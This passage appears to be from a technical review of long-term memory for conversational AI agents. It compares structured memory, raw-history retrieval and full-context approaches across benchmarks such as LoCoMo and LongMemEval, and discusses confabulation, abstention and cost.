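Much of this failure seems to come from deference to the user. When Yu and colleagues instructed the model that the user's assumption might be wrong, alignment rose to between 60% and 80%, depending on the memory or retrieval system. Without the instruction, no system had exceeded 13% with either of the two main models. Alignment reached 87% to 100% when they split the task in two, so that the model listed any inconsistencies before writing the reply. Grounding also rose, but only to between 59% and 80%, so the models often detected a mistake without using all the evidence that would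 correct it.

The user was wrong in every one of these cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent "correct" a user whose memory was accurate. A developer would need that figure before putting the instruction into a product, especially since the agent's records may be wrong.

### Conversational Hallucination Drift

*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a study by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya posted on the website of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes four types of memory error: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. It uses "omission" for cases where the model honestly signals that it could not retrieve the answer. Confabulation can occur even when the correct answer is already in the prompt. The name "commission" suggests an invented statement, and "distortion" an altered detail.

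They tested an agent with episodic retrieval on LongMemEval, using the open model Qwen3-32B. Three annotators independently labelled all 500 questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the annotators would have agreed 40% of the time by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.91 would mean they agreed about 95% of the time. People can evidently apply the labels consistently. Their agreement is weaker evidence of what caused the error, since three people can all see that the answer was in the prompt without knowing why the model missed it.

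Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval can reduce omissions but does little to reduce confabulation, so developers also need to work on faithful generation. The distinction is useful because users can see the failure when an agent says it found nothing, whereas a confabulated answer looks like any other answer.

The claim that better retrieval does little to reduce confabulation is less certain. A prompt can contain the right answer along with outdated and irrelevant records, which better retrieval could filter out. Poikarayil and colleagues showed how much damage a single outdated statement can do.

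The agent also performed poorly. It answered 24.9% of the questions correctly, about the same as a commercial memory product running on GPT-3.5 and far below ENGRAM's 71.4% on LongMemEval-S. (The abstract does not give the denominator, but 24.9% would fit 117 of the 470 questions that have answers, and no whole number out of all 500.) An agent that gets three-quarters of its questions wrong may make different kinds of errors from one that gets a quarter wrong.

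The study shows that confabulation happens but not how often, because the abstract gives no count for each type of error. Yuan and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the rate in a newer model. Their two kinds of reply failure together occurred on 4.4% to 9.5% of all questions, though they used a different test and different definitions.

### Why models guess

Abstaining, or declining to answer, is a separate ability from recall. An agent that always finds the right record may still invent an answer when no record exists. An agent that declines readily may also refuse questions it could have answered, so a test of abstention has to measure the rates of correct and unnecessary refusals separately.

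*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to how developers train and score models. In its initial training, a model learns to produce plausible text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn, so it will produce plausible errors about them even if its training text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to admit uncertainty, but developers mostly judge their models by tests that reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

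On such a test guessing always pays. Let p be the chance that a guess is right and c the penalty for a wrong answer:

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. A guess is then worthwhile when p, the probability of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c). Without a penalty, any chance above zero justifies a guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the required confidence in the instructions, so that the same rule applies to every model and the model can use it to decide when to decline.

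Tests of conversational memory have the same fault. Suppose a user asks for the name of her old dentist, and a vaguely worded record gives the model a 30% chance of guessing right. On LoCoMo or LongMemEval, the guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. With a one-point penalty for errors, the guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

In LongMemEval, an agent earns points for declining to answer the 30 unanswerable questions, but it loses a point whenever it declines a question it would have guessed correctly. Studies that drop LoCoMo's adversarial questions, as *ENGRAM* does, give no credit for declining.

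### When the search finds nothing useful

A minimum similarity score lets a search return nothing when every match is poor. But if the question is about dentists, an irrelevant record about dentists can still score higher than a relevant one that is worded unusually. Another model can judge whether the retrieved records answer the question, but this requires an extra call.

If the retrieved records don't answer the user's question, the agent can search again, check the original conversation, ask the user, or decline to answer. When it declines, it should say "I have no record of that" rather than "You never told me that", which may be false because extraction could have lost the information. The agent can still answer a general question, such as how to register with a dentist, from its parameters or a search of world knowledge, as long as it doesn't present the answer as something the user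 said.

### Synthius-Mem and the questions with false premises

*Synthius-Mem* (Gadzhiev and Kislov, 2026) appears to have nearly solved the problem, with reported accuracy of 94.37% on LoCoMo and 99.55% on the benchmark's adversarial questions.

Their system sorts facts about a person into six domains: biography, experiences, preferences, social circle, work and psychometrics (personality scores). They compare biography to semantic memory and experiences to episodic memory. Each domain has its own record format. Language models extract the facts, and a further step removes duplicates and resolves conflicts within each domain. When a question arrives, a planning model chooses which domains to search, and software matches the question against the fields of the stored records.

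An agent passes one of these false-premise questions by refusing or hedging. GPT-4.1-mini wrote Synthius-Mem's answers and also marked each reply right or wrong. A score of 99.55% means 440 of the 442 replies passed.

Gadzhiev and Kislov attribute this to the structure of the memory. They argue that the store contains only facts that someone stated, so an empty search result is a reliable sign that a question's premise is false. An ordinary vector search always returns something, which may lead the model to answer anyway. The system also builds a separate profile for each speaker, which should help when a question credits one speaker with something the other did.

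Their own baselines make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. The last row of the table gives calculated results for a hypothetical agent that always declines to answer.

| Agent | Adversarial questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthius-Mem | 99.55% | 94.37% |
| Running summary | 97.7% | 27.86% |
| Last 20 turns | 96.5% | 31.26% |
| Retrieval of three sessions | 95.9% | 57.74% |
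| Full context | 87.8% | 85.46% |
| Always "I don't know" | 100% | 24.4% |

Three simple agents, none with typed domains, also passed at least 95.9% of the adversarial questions. The agent with a running summary failed about ten of the 442, compared with two for Synthius-Mem. Gadzhiev and Kislov point out that the sliding-window and summary agents score well trivially, because they hold too little information and refuse by default. The overall scores support this explanation, since both agents did only slightly better than one that always declines.

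The retrieval agent's result is harder to dismiss. It always received three sessions of conversation, yet it passed 95.9% of the adversarial questions while answering many of the others. A model can evidently decline to answer even when its search always returns something.

Unlike the other systems, Synthius-Mem reliably declined adversarial questions while also answering most ordinary ones. Its overall score implies that it answered about 92.7% of the non-adversarial questions correctly. The full-context agent came closest to that overall score but accepted more false premises, perhaps because it could usually find something related in the conversation.

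It is unclear whether the structure of the memory or the instruction to decline produced this result. The answering models also differed, since the baselines used Gemini 3 Flash and Synthius-Mem used GPT-4.1-mini. The paper doesn't print the answering prompt, and Gadzhiev and Kislov did not test their system without its domains or with a different instruction about declining. The *PRAGMA* results show that one added instruction can change how a model treats a false premise by 50 points or more. Testing both kinds of memory on one model, with and without an explicit instruction to decline, would separate the two causes.

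The paper also describes its 1,813 evaluation questions as the full dataset, but the released dataset has 1,986. Only four of the 446 adversarial questions are missing, so the omissions hardly affect the 99.55% figure, but they make the overall score harder to compare with others.

An empty result is also less reliable than Gadzhiev and Kislov suggest. Their system deliberately discards minor details, such as the name of a restaurant someone mentioned once, and it answered only 57.66% of questions about such details correctly. Once a detail is discarded, the store looks the same as if the user had never mentioned it. Declining to answer is still better than inventing an answer, but the agent cannot conclude from an empty result that the user's premise is false.

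### Tying each claim to evidence

A stricter approach is to allow a reply to contain only what the evidence supports. Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*, express this as a formal rule in JANUS, a design for assistive robots. At each turn t, the system collects an evidence bundle with two parts:

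B_t = (W_t, E_t)

W_t is a short working context drawn from memory, and E_t is whatever the system retrieved from an outside database. The reply y_t should then satisfy

Claims(y_t) ⊆ Supp(B_t) ∪ SafeDefaults

Everything in the reply should have support in the bundle, except statements that need none, such as clarifying questions or admissions of uncertainty.

Before the system replies, one module decides whether recent history and a compact set of core facts are enough, or whether to search the long-term archive as well. A module called Inner Speech checks whether the request is complete. It can then proceed, ask for clarification, switch to another subject or reject the request. Another module writes the database query. If a user asks how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu, the system looks up the dish and writes a reply from the result.

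The formula states a target. JANUS gives the evidence to the module that writes the reply, but Belcamino and colleagues do not describe a later step that splits the finished reply into claims and removes those without support. WikiChat checks the model's own claims, but before drafting the reply.

Belcamino and colleagues tested the modules separately, using Llama 4 Scout. Inner Speech correctly decided whether to proceed in all 40 test cases. All 30 database queries ran, and their results overlapped 96.7% with the expected ones. They tested the module that writes replies on 31 cases that supplied the user's request, the query and the database results. The replies closely resembled the reference texts, and human raters gave a sample of 30 an average of 4.44 out of 5 for relevance to the context.

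Neither measure counts unsupported claims, so the tests do not show how often a reply broke the rule. The reply cases also contained database results rather than memories of past conversations. Belcamino and colleagues did not test the whole system in long conversations, where a mistake by one module could cause errors in another. They describe such testing as the next step.

*MemFail* (2026) uses a much simpler method, prompting the model to restate any memories it relied on or to state that it used none. Software can then check whether those memories were in the prompt. But the model generates this list the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so it may name a memory that did not influence the answer or does not support it. Fan and colleagues found the same weakness in models that cite web sources.

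Checking each claim against the text it cites would catch more of these errors. For claims about the user, the check should use the original conversation if the agent still has it, because a reply that repeats a wrong record will pass a check against that record.

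## Comparison with raw-history retrieval and full-context agents

An agent that keeps old conversations to check its replies could also answer directly from those conversations, either by searching the text when a question arrives or by giving the model all of it. Neither method needs a language model to write records beforehand, so extracting records is worthwhile only if it works better than both.

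### What a fair comparison holds equal

Agents that store different things usually differ in other ways that can decide the result. In a fair comparison, both agents use the same answering model and prompt, and the same embeddings for search. If one agent has a reranker (a second model that reads each search result beside the question and moves the best ones to the top), so does the other. Both supply the date of each item and a similar number of tokens, and the same judge marks the answers.

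The choice of embedding model alone can reverse a result. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, a raw-history agent using MiniLM, a small embedding model from 2021, answered 63.2% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly. LightMem, the best of the six memory systems tested, scored 64.0% with the same model. The raw-history agent's score rose to 78.0% with the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so upgrading only that agent would turn LightMem's 0.8-point lead into a 14-point deficit.

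Dates can matter even more. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, ran two raw-history agents on the same LoCoMo conversations. Both stored text in 512-character pieces and used a reranker. The simpler agent correctly answered 16.5% of the questions about time, while the other answered 50.2%. On the remaining 378 questions, the simpler agent did slightly better, with 160 correct answers to 146. The most likely explanation for the gap on questions about time is that the second agent gave the model each session's date along with the text, although it also searched by keyword and considered more results.

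The same number of records can also contain different amounts of text. In An's main comparison, 15 extracted records averaged 1,191 tokens, and 15 pieces of conversation averaged 2,127.

### Six memory systems and the raw text

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* compares six public memory systems with raw-history retrieval and a full-context agent. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote both the records and the answers, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The researchers used LongMemEval-S and BEAM-100K, which has 20 long conversations with 20 questions each.

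In the first two columns of results below, each memory system uses its original search method. For the third, the researchers skipped the search and supplied every record that came from the turns containing the answer. The last column shows the time a data-centre GPU took to build the memory of one LongMemEval-S conversation.

| Agent | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K | BEAM-100K, right evidence supplied | Minutes to build |
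|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, all turns | 78.0% | 56.0% | 77.7% | 0 |
| Raw history, user's turns only | 72.0% | 55.9% | 73.3% | 0 |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 6.2 |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 55.0% | 87.9 |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 59.1% | 41.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 79.5% | 8.3 |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% | 78.8% | 215.1 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 62.1% | 24.4 |
| Full context | 22.2% | 24.4% | – | 0 |

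No memory system beat raw-history retrieval on either set, though MemoryBank came within about two points on BEAM-100K. The third column helps explain why. MemoryBank and A-Mem keep the original wording beside their summaries or notes, and with the right records they did as well as the raw text, so their losses came from the search. The other four scored 9 to 23 points below the raw text even with the right records, which suggests that extraction dropped part of the answer. On questions about updated facts, Mem0 scored 32.5% with the right records, against 72.5% for the raw text, although revising old facts is one of its main functions.

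The model that writes the records also matters. When GPT-4o mini replaced Qwen3 in this role, Mem0's score on BEAM-100K rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. The other systems' scores changed by about five points or less, and none overtook raw-history retrieval.

To remove differences in search, the researchers then tested every system with the same answering prompt and the same 64 combinations of eight search methods and eight length limits. Raw-history retrieval still did best overall. With 1,000 tokens of text, it led on all six types of answerable question in LongMemEval-S, by 9.7 points on updated facts but only 0.8 on questions about time. Each comparison was between the best of three raw-history agents and the best of six memory systems, so chance should have favoured the memory systems.

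Memory systems did better when the answering model was very small. On LongMemEval-S, a memory system led at every token limit with Qwen3-1.7B, but only at the tightest limit, 200 tokens, with larger models. It may be easier for a weak model to find the answer in a short list of facts than in a page of conversation.

### More evidence, used less well

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, built a stronger raw-history agent called RAW-RAG. It works in four steps:

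1. The software cuts the dated conversation into overlapping windows of 256 tokens.
2. Dense retrieval finds the 128 windows closest in meaning to the question.
3. A reranker scores each window together with the question and keeps the best 15.
4. The answering model reads those windows and works out which facts are current.

The evaluation covered seven pairings of a question set with an answering model. MEME has 100 simulated histories in which facts change and depend on one another, and MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions from 14 sources.

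| Question set | Answering model | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | MemMachine, 88.12 | +0.95 |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | EverMemOS, 93.05 | +0.65 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | Memora, 87.40 | +0.13 |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | MemMachine, 37.06 | +2.24 |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | MemMachine, 44.71 | −1.52 |
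| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | Memora, 43.84 | +4.48 |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | Memora, 47.88 | +5.53 |

RAW-RAG came first in six of the seven rows, but the first three are effectively ties. Its lead on LongMemEval-S is less than one question in 500. Small gaps on LoCoMo mean little because penfieldlabs found errors in its reference answers and judging. Bao and colleagues also took many of the rival scores on these two benchmarks from earlier papers. The results on MEME and MemoryAgentBench are stronger evidence because every system went through the same procedure. MemMachine, the closest rival in three rows, also searches the original sentences, so those rows compare two ways of searching raw text.

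To explain the results, Bao and colleagues split performance into two parts:

coverage = questions for which the retrieved text was sufficient / all questions

utilization = correct answers to those questions / questions for which the text was sufficient

An LLM judge decided which evidence counted as sufficient on MemoryAgentBench, while MEME used fixed rules. The table also gives the number of correct answers with sufficient evidence, calculated by multiplying the two rates by the number of questions. EMem stores short statements of events that stay close to the original wording.

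| System | MemoryAgentBench: coverage | Utilization | Correct, of 2,071 | MEME: coverage | Utilization | Correct, of 1,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 45.29% | 84.43% | 792 | 76.35% | 73.76% | 669 |
| Mem0 | 40.03% | 82.39% | 683 | 63.22% | 65.51% | 492 |
| EMem | 34.72% | 89.71% | 645 | 50.08% | 86.55% | 515 |
| MemMachine | 21.54% | 84.30% | 376 | 70.37% | 82.66% | 691 |

RAW-RAG found sufficient evidence most often on both sets, but the model made better use of what EMem found. On MEME, MemMachine found sufficient evidence less often than RAW-RAG, but the model made better use of it, so MemMachine ended with 22 more of these correct answers.

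Lower utilization doesn't necessarily mean that raw text is harder to read. A system with low coverage may find evidence mainly for the easy questions, which the model would answer well whatever the evidence's format. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that each system's rate comes from a different set of questions. Still, raw text leaves the model more work because it can contain both an old value and the new one.

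Raw history also keeps the reasons for a change. Suppose a user says that she always joins the gym nearest her office, and later says that the office has moved. To name her gym, the agent needs both of those statements as well as a list of gyms. When a system had retrieved the values needed for a MEME question, it also had the order of events or chain of dependencies 62% of the time for RAW-RAG, 48% for Mem0 and 10% for MemU, another memory product.

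Neither approach handles these chains well. When one change should alter another fact, RAW-RAG with DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 3.66% of the questions correctly, and the best memory system answered 9.15%. The same model scored 48.17% with the full history and 82.32% with only the evidence it needed. The search often misses a link, for example because the message about the office doesn't mention gyms. A full-context agent has a large advantage on this kind of question, as long as the history fits in the context window and the model can reason over it.

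Adding more processing to RAW-RAG lowered its score on MemoryAgentBench with GPT-4o-mini. The original scored 48.32, versions with added summaries or a graph scored about 42.5, and a version built on extracted facts scored 28.70. Bao and colleagues also found that only 4.39% of Mem0's decisions on LoCoMo were updates or deletions, and that turning both off raised its accuracy from 67.36% to 69.42%.

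### When only the stored text changes

The memory systems in these two studies differ in many details of how they organise and search records. One experiment isolated the effect of extraction by building a single system and changing only what it stored. In one version, GPT-4o-mini read 40 turns at a time and wrote typed records, such as facts, decisions and events, each with a short quotation. The other version stored pieces of the conversation unaltered. Both used the same search, reranker and judge, and GPT-4o wrote the answers.

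The LoCoMo column covers the 699 questions that involve several facts, dates or general knowledge.

| What the model could read | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conversation | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Pieces and extracted records | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Extracted records | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| The last five turns | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Nothing but the question | 2.3% | – |
| The whole conversation | 59.9% | – |

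Extraction lowered scores by 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 22.0 on LongMemEval-S. The loss was 33.3 points on LoCoMo's 841 single-fact questions. Allowing more records, so that both versions supplied a similar amount of text, recovered only 1.2 of the 15.9 points. The gap widened to 20.7 points when Claude models wrote the records and answers.

Part of the loss comes from cutting the conversation into small items. A store of single unaltered sentences beat the extracted records by 5.7 points but trailed the larger pieces. An attributes 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap to item size. Most of the rest seems to come from missing wording. When An deleted words from the stored pieces at random, accuracy fell steadily from 43.9% with the full text to 9.0% with a fifth of the text.

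Keeping both the extracted records and the pieces of original text scored slightly below keeping the pieces alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Extraction therefore does little harm if the original text remains searchable, though it did not detectably improve scores on these questions.

Extraction did help in an artificial test by An, who planted facts in conversations so that each fitted one record type exactly, then asked questions that combined two or three of them. The pass rate was 81.0% with the extracted records, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval, and about 25% with the pieces in An's own pipeline. Extraction can work well when a developer knows in advance what people will ask, but in open conversation the model must decide what to keep before anyone has asked.

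Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, compared a memory system built on extracted facts with retrieval over the original dialogue and found that the facts led to the relevant evidence more often. A search for "career", for example, returned many raw sentences that mentioned a job or career in passing, while one extracted fact could sum up what several turns had established. But extraction also lost information. The facts contained 14.5% less of the wording of the reference answers than the dialogue did, and in one case extraction had dropped the word "trans" from a description.

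The two raw-history agents are very different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with RAW-RAG having the best coverage. In Sun and colleagues' answer tests, plain retrieval supplied about 1,100 tokens, while RAW-RAG reranks 128 candidates and supplies about 4,800 tokens on LoCoMo. Facts probably fit more relevant evidence into a short prompt, and raw text does as well when the prompt has more room and a reranker filters the results.

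Sun and colleagues' system, TriMem, searches stored facts, follows a link from each one to the original dialogue, and writes a profile of each person. With GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, it scored 82.80% on LongMemEval-S, a few points below RAW-RAG with the same model, although the two teams judged answers differently. Removing either the dialogue or the profiles lowered TriMem's results on LoCoMo.

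### Searching more than once

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReFind, an agent that searches unaltered chat logs the way people do. People seldom find an old message with a single query. They try a word, scroll around the result, remember roughly when the conversation took place, and try again.

ReFind searches with BM25 rather than embeddings. BM25 is a standard keyword formula that scores a turn by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The model writes a query, reads the results, and saves useful passages as notes. It can search up to four times before answering from the notes. Each result comes with the two turns before and after it. The model can limit a search to a range of dates, and the software skips sessions it has already returned.

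The software also favours turns from sessions with several matches:

score = 1 / (60 + rank of the turn) + 1 / (60 + rank of its session)

For example, the turn ranked 8th among all turns scores 1/68 + 1/61 = 0.0311 if it comes from the top-ranked session. It then places above the top-ranked turn from the 12th-ranked session, which scores 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303, even though its own words match the query less well.

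With GPT-4o-mini, ReFind averaged 58.2 across six question sets. HippoRAG 2, the best of the structured systems, averaged 53.2, a single BM25 search 48.8, the model with a long context 41.1, and Mem0 25.1. Li and colleagues took the other scores from an earlier paper that used the same answering model. ReFind and HippoRAG 2 nearly tied on the LongMemEval questions, scoring 51.3 and 50.7. On questions that combined several updated facts, ReFind had the highest score, but it was only 8.8.

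A further test used GPT-5-mini on 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 15 with histories of about 500,000 tokens.

| Version | 50 questions | 15 questions, longer histories |
|---|---|---|
| ReFind | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Only one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Repeated search without the chat features | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Long context | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Repeated searching and the chat features both seem to help, but the samples are small. In the second column, a single question changes the score by 6.7 points.

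ReFind can search a new message as soon as it arrives, without any model calls to build an index. Instead, it makes about five calls per question, so it suits an archive that people consult occasionally better than a chatbot that must reply at once.

### Reading everything, and what it costs

Full-context agents have had very different results on LongMemEval-S, depending mainly on the model.

| Answering model | Correct with the full history | Reported in |
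|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% | *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.2% | *ENGRAM* |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | *LongMemEval* |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6% | Bao and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | *Beyond the Context Window* |

The figure for Qwen3 is low partly because the researchers cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens, which removed some of the evidence. The figures also come from different judges and prompts. Even so, a memory system that scores 70% looks much better than GPT-4o-mini but worse than GPT-5-mini.

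*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compares GPT-5-mini's answers when given the full conversation history with its answers when given facts that Mem0 extracted using a cheaper model, GPT-5-nano. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% with the full history and 49.0% with the extracted facts. On LoCoMo, it scored 92.9% with the full history and 57.7% with the facts. The gap was much smaller on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether an agent stays consistent with a user's stable traits. There it scored 69.8% with the full history and 62.5% with the facts.

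They also worked out when memory becomes cheaper. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for the start of a prompt that they have processed recently, which helps a full-context agent that sends the same history again and again. For N questions about one history, the costs are:

full context = cost of the first question + (N − 1) × cost of a later question

memory = cost of writing the facts + N × cost of a question

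With a history of about 100,000 tokens, the first full-context question cost $0.0265 and each later one about $0.0036. Writing the facts to memory cost about $0.0437, and each question after that cost $0.0013. Memory became cheaper in total at the tenth question. After 20 questions, memory had cost about $0.070 and full context $0.095, a saving of 26%.

These totals count right and wrong answers equally. At the accuracies on LongMemEval-S, 20 questions would yield about 10 correct answers from memory, at $0.0071 each, and 16 from the full history, at $0.0057 each. Per correct answer, memory would become cheaper only after about 37 questions. The full-context figures also assume that the provider still has the history cached, which may not be true if the user returns the next day.

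Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit did not price raw-history retrieval, which avoids the cost of writing facts to memory. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, raw-history retrieval used about 1,800 tokens per question on LongMemEval-S, compared with roughly 1,000 tokens of facts in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's study. At GPT-5-mini's price, the extra text costs around $0.0002 per question, so memory might need some 200 questions to recover the cost of writing the facts. An's figures also suggest that the savings from memory are limited. Extracted records cost about 40% less per question than pieces of conversation, but nearly as much per 1,000 correct answers ($11.90 compared with $12.50).

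### Studies in which typed memory won

*ENGRAM*, Milosevic and *RecMem* all reported that agents with structured memory outperformed their baselines. The choice of baselines explains most of the conflict with the results above. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier studies and found that several raw-history baselines searched large blocks of text, returned very few results or had no reranker.

The plain retrieval agent in *ENGRAM* read only two short pieces of conversation and scored 60.03% on LoCoMo. RAW-RAG scored 89.07% with the same answering model, above ENGRAM's own 77.55%. Milosevic's retrieval agent did not receive the latest messages. *RecMem* compared its system mainly with other memory products, and its 81.10% on LoCoMo is below RAW-RAG's 93.70% with GPT-4.1-mini.

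Full-context baselines vary just as widely. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini answered 39.57% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly with the full history, while Bao and colleagues report 65.60% for the same model and questions. Sun and colleagues average over question types instead of questions, but that explains little of the gap. On LoCoMo, Sun and colleagues report a word-overlap score of 17.85 for this baseline, while Bao and colleagues reprint a score of 53.30. Longer answers lower that score, so different prompts could be responsible. TriMem's lead over full context would shrink considerably against the higher baseline.

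Structured memory still has some advantages over a stronger baseline. It did better with very small models and very short prompts, and on PersonaMem-v2, where RAW-RAG came third with 49.62%, behind EverMemOS (53.25%) and MemOS (50.72%). Both of those systems keep a user profile, which can combine small hints from many conversations. A search for the 15 best passages may miss most of those hints.

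### Declining to answer

None of these comparisons counts the false statements in replies to ordinary questions. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a wrong answer was made up, as it was in one of Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's examples. A user asked how many days had passed between two museum visits, and the correct answer was seven. The stored facts included neither date, but the agent answered "0 days" instead of saying that the dates were missing.

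The closest measure is how often an agent declines a question that the conversation cannot answer. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) reports this for LoCoMo's adversarial questions. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each kind of agent handled correctly. The first two rows show the best agent of each kind.

| Test | Raw-history retrieval | Structured memory | Full context |
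|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, LongMemEval-S (30 questions) | 70.0 | 76.7 | – |
| The same study, BEAM-100K (40 questions) | 61.2 | 76.2 | – |
| An, LongMemEval-S (30 questions) | 46.7 | 43.3 | – |
| An, LoCoMo (446 questions) | 6.5 | 15.0 | – |
| Terranova and colleagues, LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | 84.3 | 64.9 | 52.9 |

Structured memory's most consistent advantage was in declining to answer, where it did better in three of the five rows, but the evidence is thin. Its 6.7-point lead on LongMemEval-S amounts to two questions. A different memory system led on each of the first two sets, so no single design was reliably better. An also suggests that the extracted store did better on LoCoMo because it held less, which gave the model fewer details it might wrongly repeat.

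Results differ much more between studies than between kinds of memory. On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, raw-history retrieval succeeded 6.5% of the time in An's test and 84.3% in Terranova and colleagues'. On the 30 unanswerable questions in LongMemEval-S, An's main raw-history agent scored 46.7% and a simpler one scored 70.0%, while Bao and colleagues' published totals imply about 83% for RAW-RAG. The prompt, the answering model and the scoring rule probably account for most of the variation between studies. For instance, Terranova and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the phrase "no information available".

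Whether the model declines an unanswerable question also depends on what the search returns. When the researchers gave the model only the right evidence for each BEAM-100K question, the unanswerable questions had no evidence to supply, so their prompts stated that no relevant memories had been found. The model then declined all 40, whichever store it was using. With ordinary search, it received related but useless text and often answered anyway. Each of the three methods An tried for making the agent refuse more often lowered its accuracy on answerable questions.

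Terranova and colleagues conclude that episodic memory helps models recognise the limits of their knowledge, but they use "episodic" in an unusual sense. Their semantic memory includes plain retrieval of past utterances, which most researchers would call a record of episodes. Their episodic memory holds the model's attempts at questions about the first LoCoMo conversation, along with the correct answers and the model's written reflections on its mistakes. For each new question, the software adds the three most similar attempts to the prompt as examples. This is closer to studying corrected practice questions than to remembering a conversation, and a deployed chatbot seldom has access to the correct answers this method requires.

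The effect on declining depended on the model:

| Model | Full context | Raw-history retrieval | Retrieval with practice examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 25.9 | 14.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The examples greatly helped the weakest model, made no difference to the second and made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. Qwen's high scores are less impressive than they look, because it did poorly on the answerable questions and seems to have declined many of them too. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model tested, did worse with A-Mem's linked notes than with plain retrieval on every type of question, although Terranova and colleagues recommend more complex memory for stronger models.

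Testing an agent with no history would show how much a model invents without memory. Among these studies, only An's includes such an agent, which scored 2.3% on LoCoMo, and An tested it only on answerable questions. The nearest substitute is the agent that could read only the last five turns. It correctly declined 93.3% of LongMemEval-S's unanswerable questions but got only 11.8% of the whole set right. Gadzhiev and Kislov's simplest agents showed the same pattern.

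Evidence from live users is even scarcer. *MMAG* (December 2025) describes Heero, a chatbot that stores a long-term biography of each user along with past conversations, and reports better engagement and retention. Those results don't show whether the memory made Heero's replies more accurate, because people may keep using a chatbot they find pleasant even when its replies are wrong.
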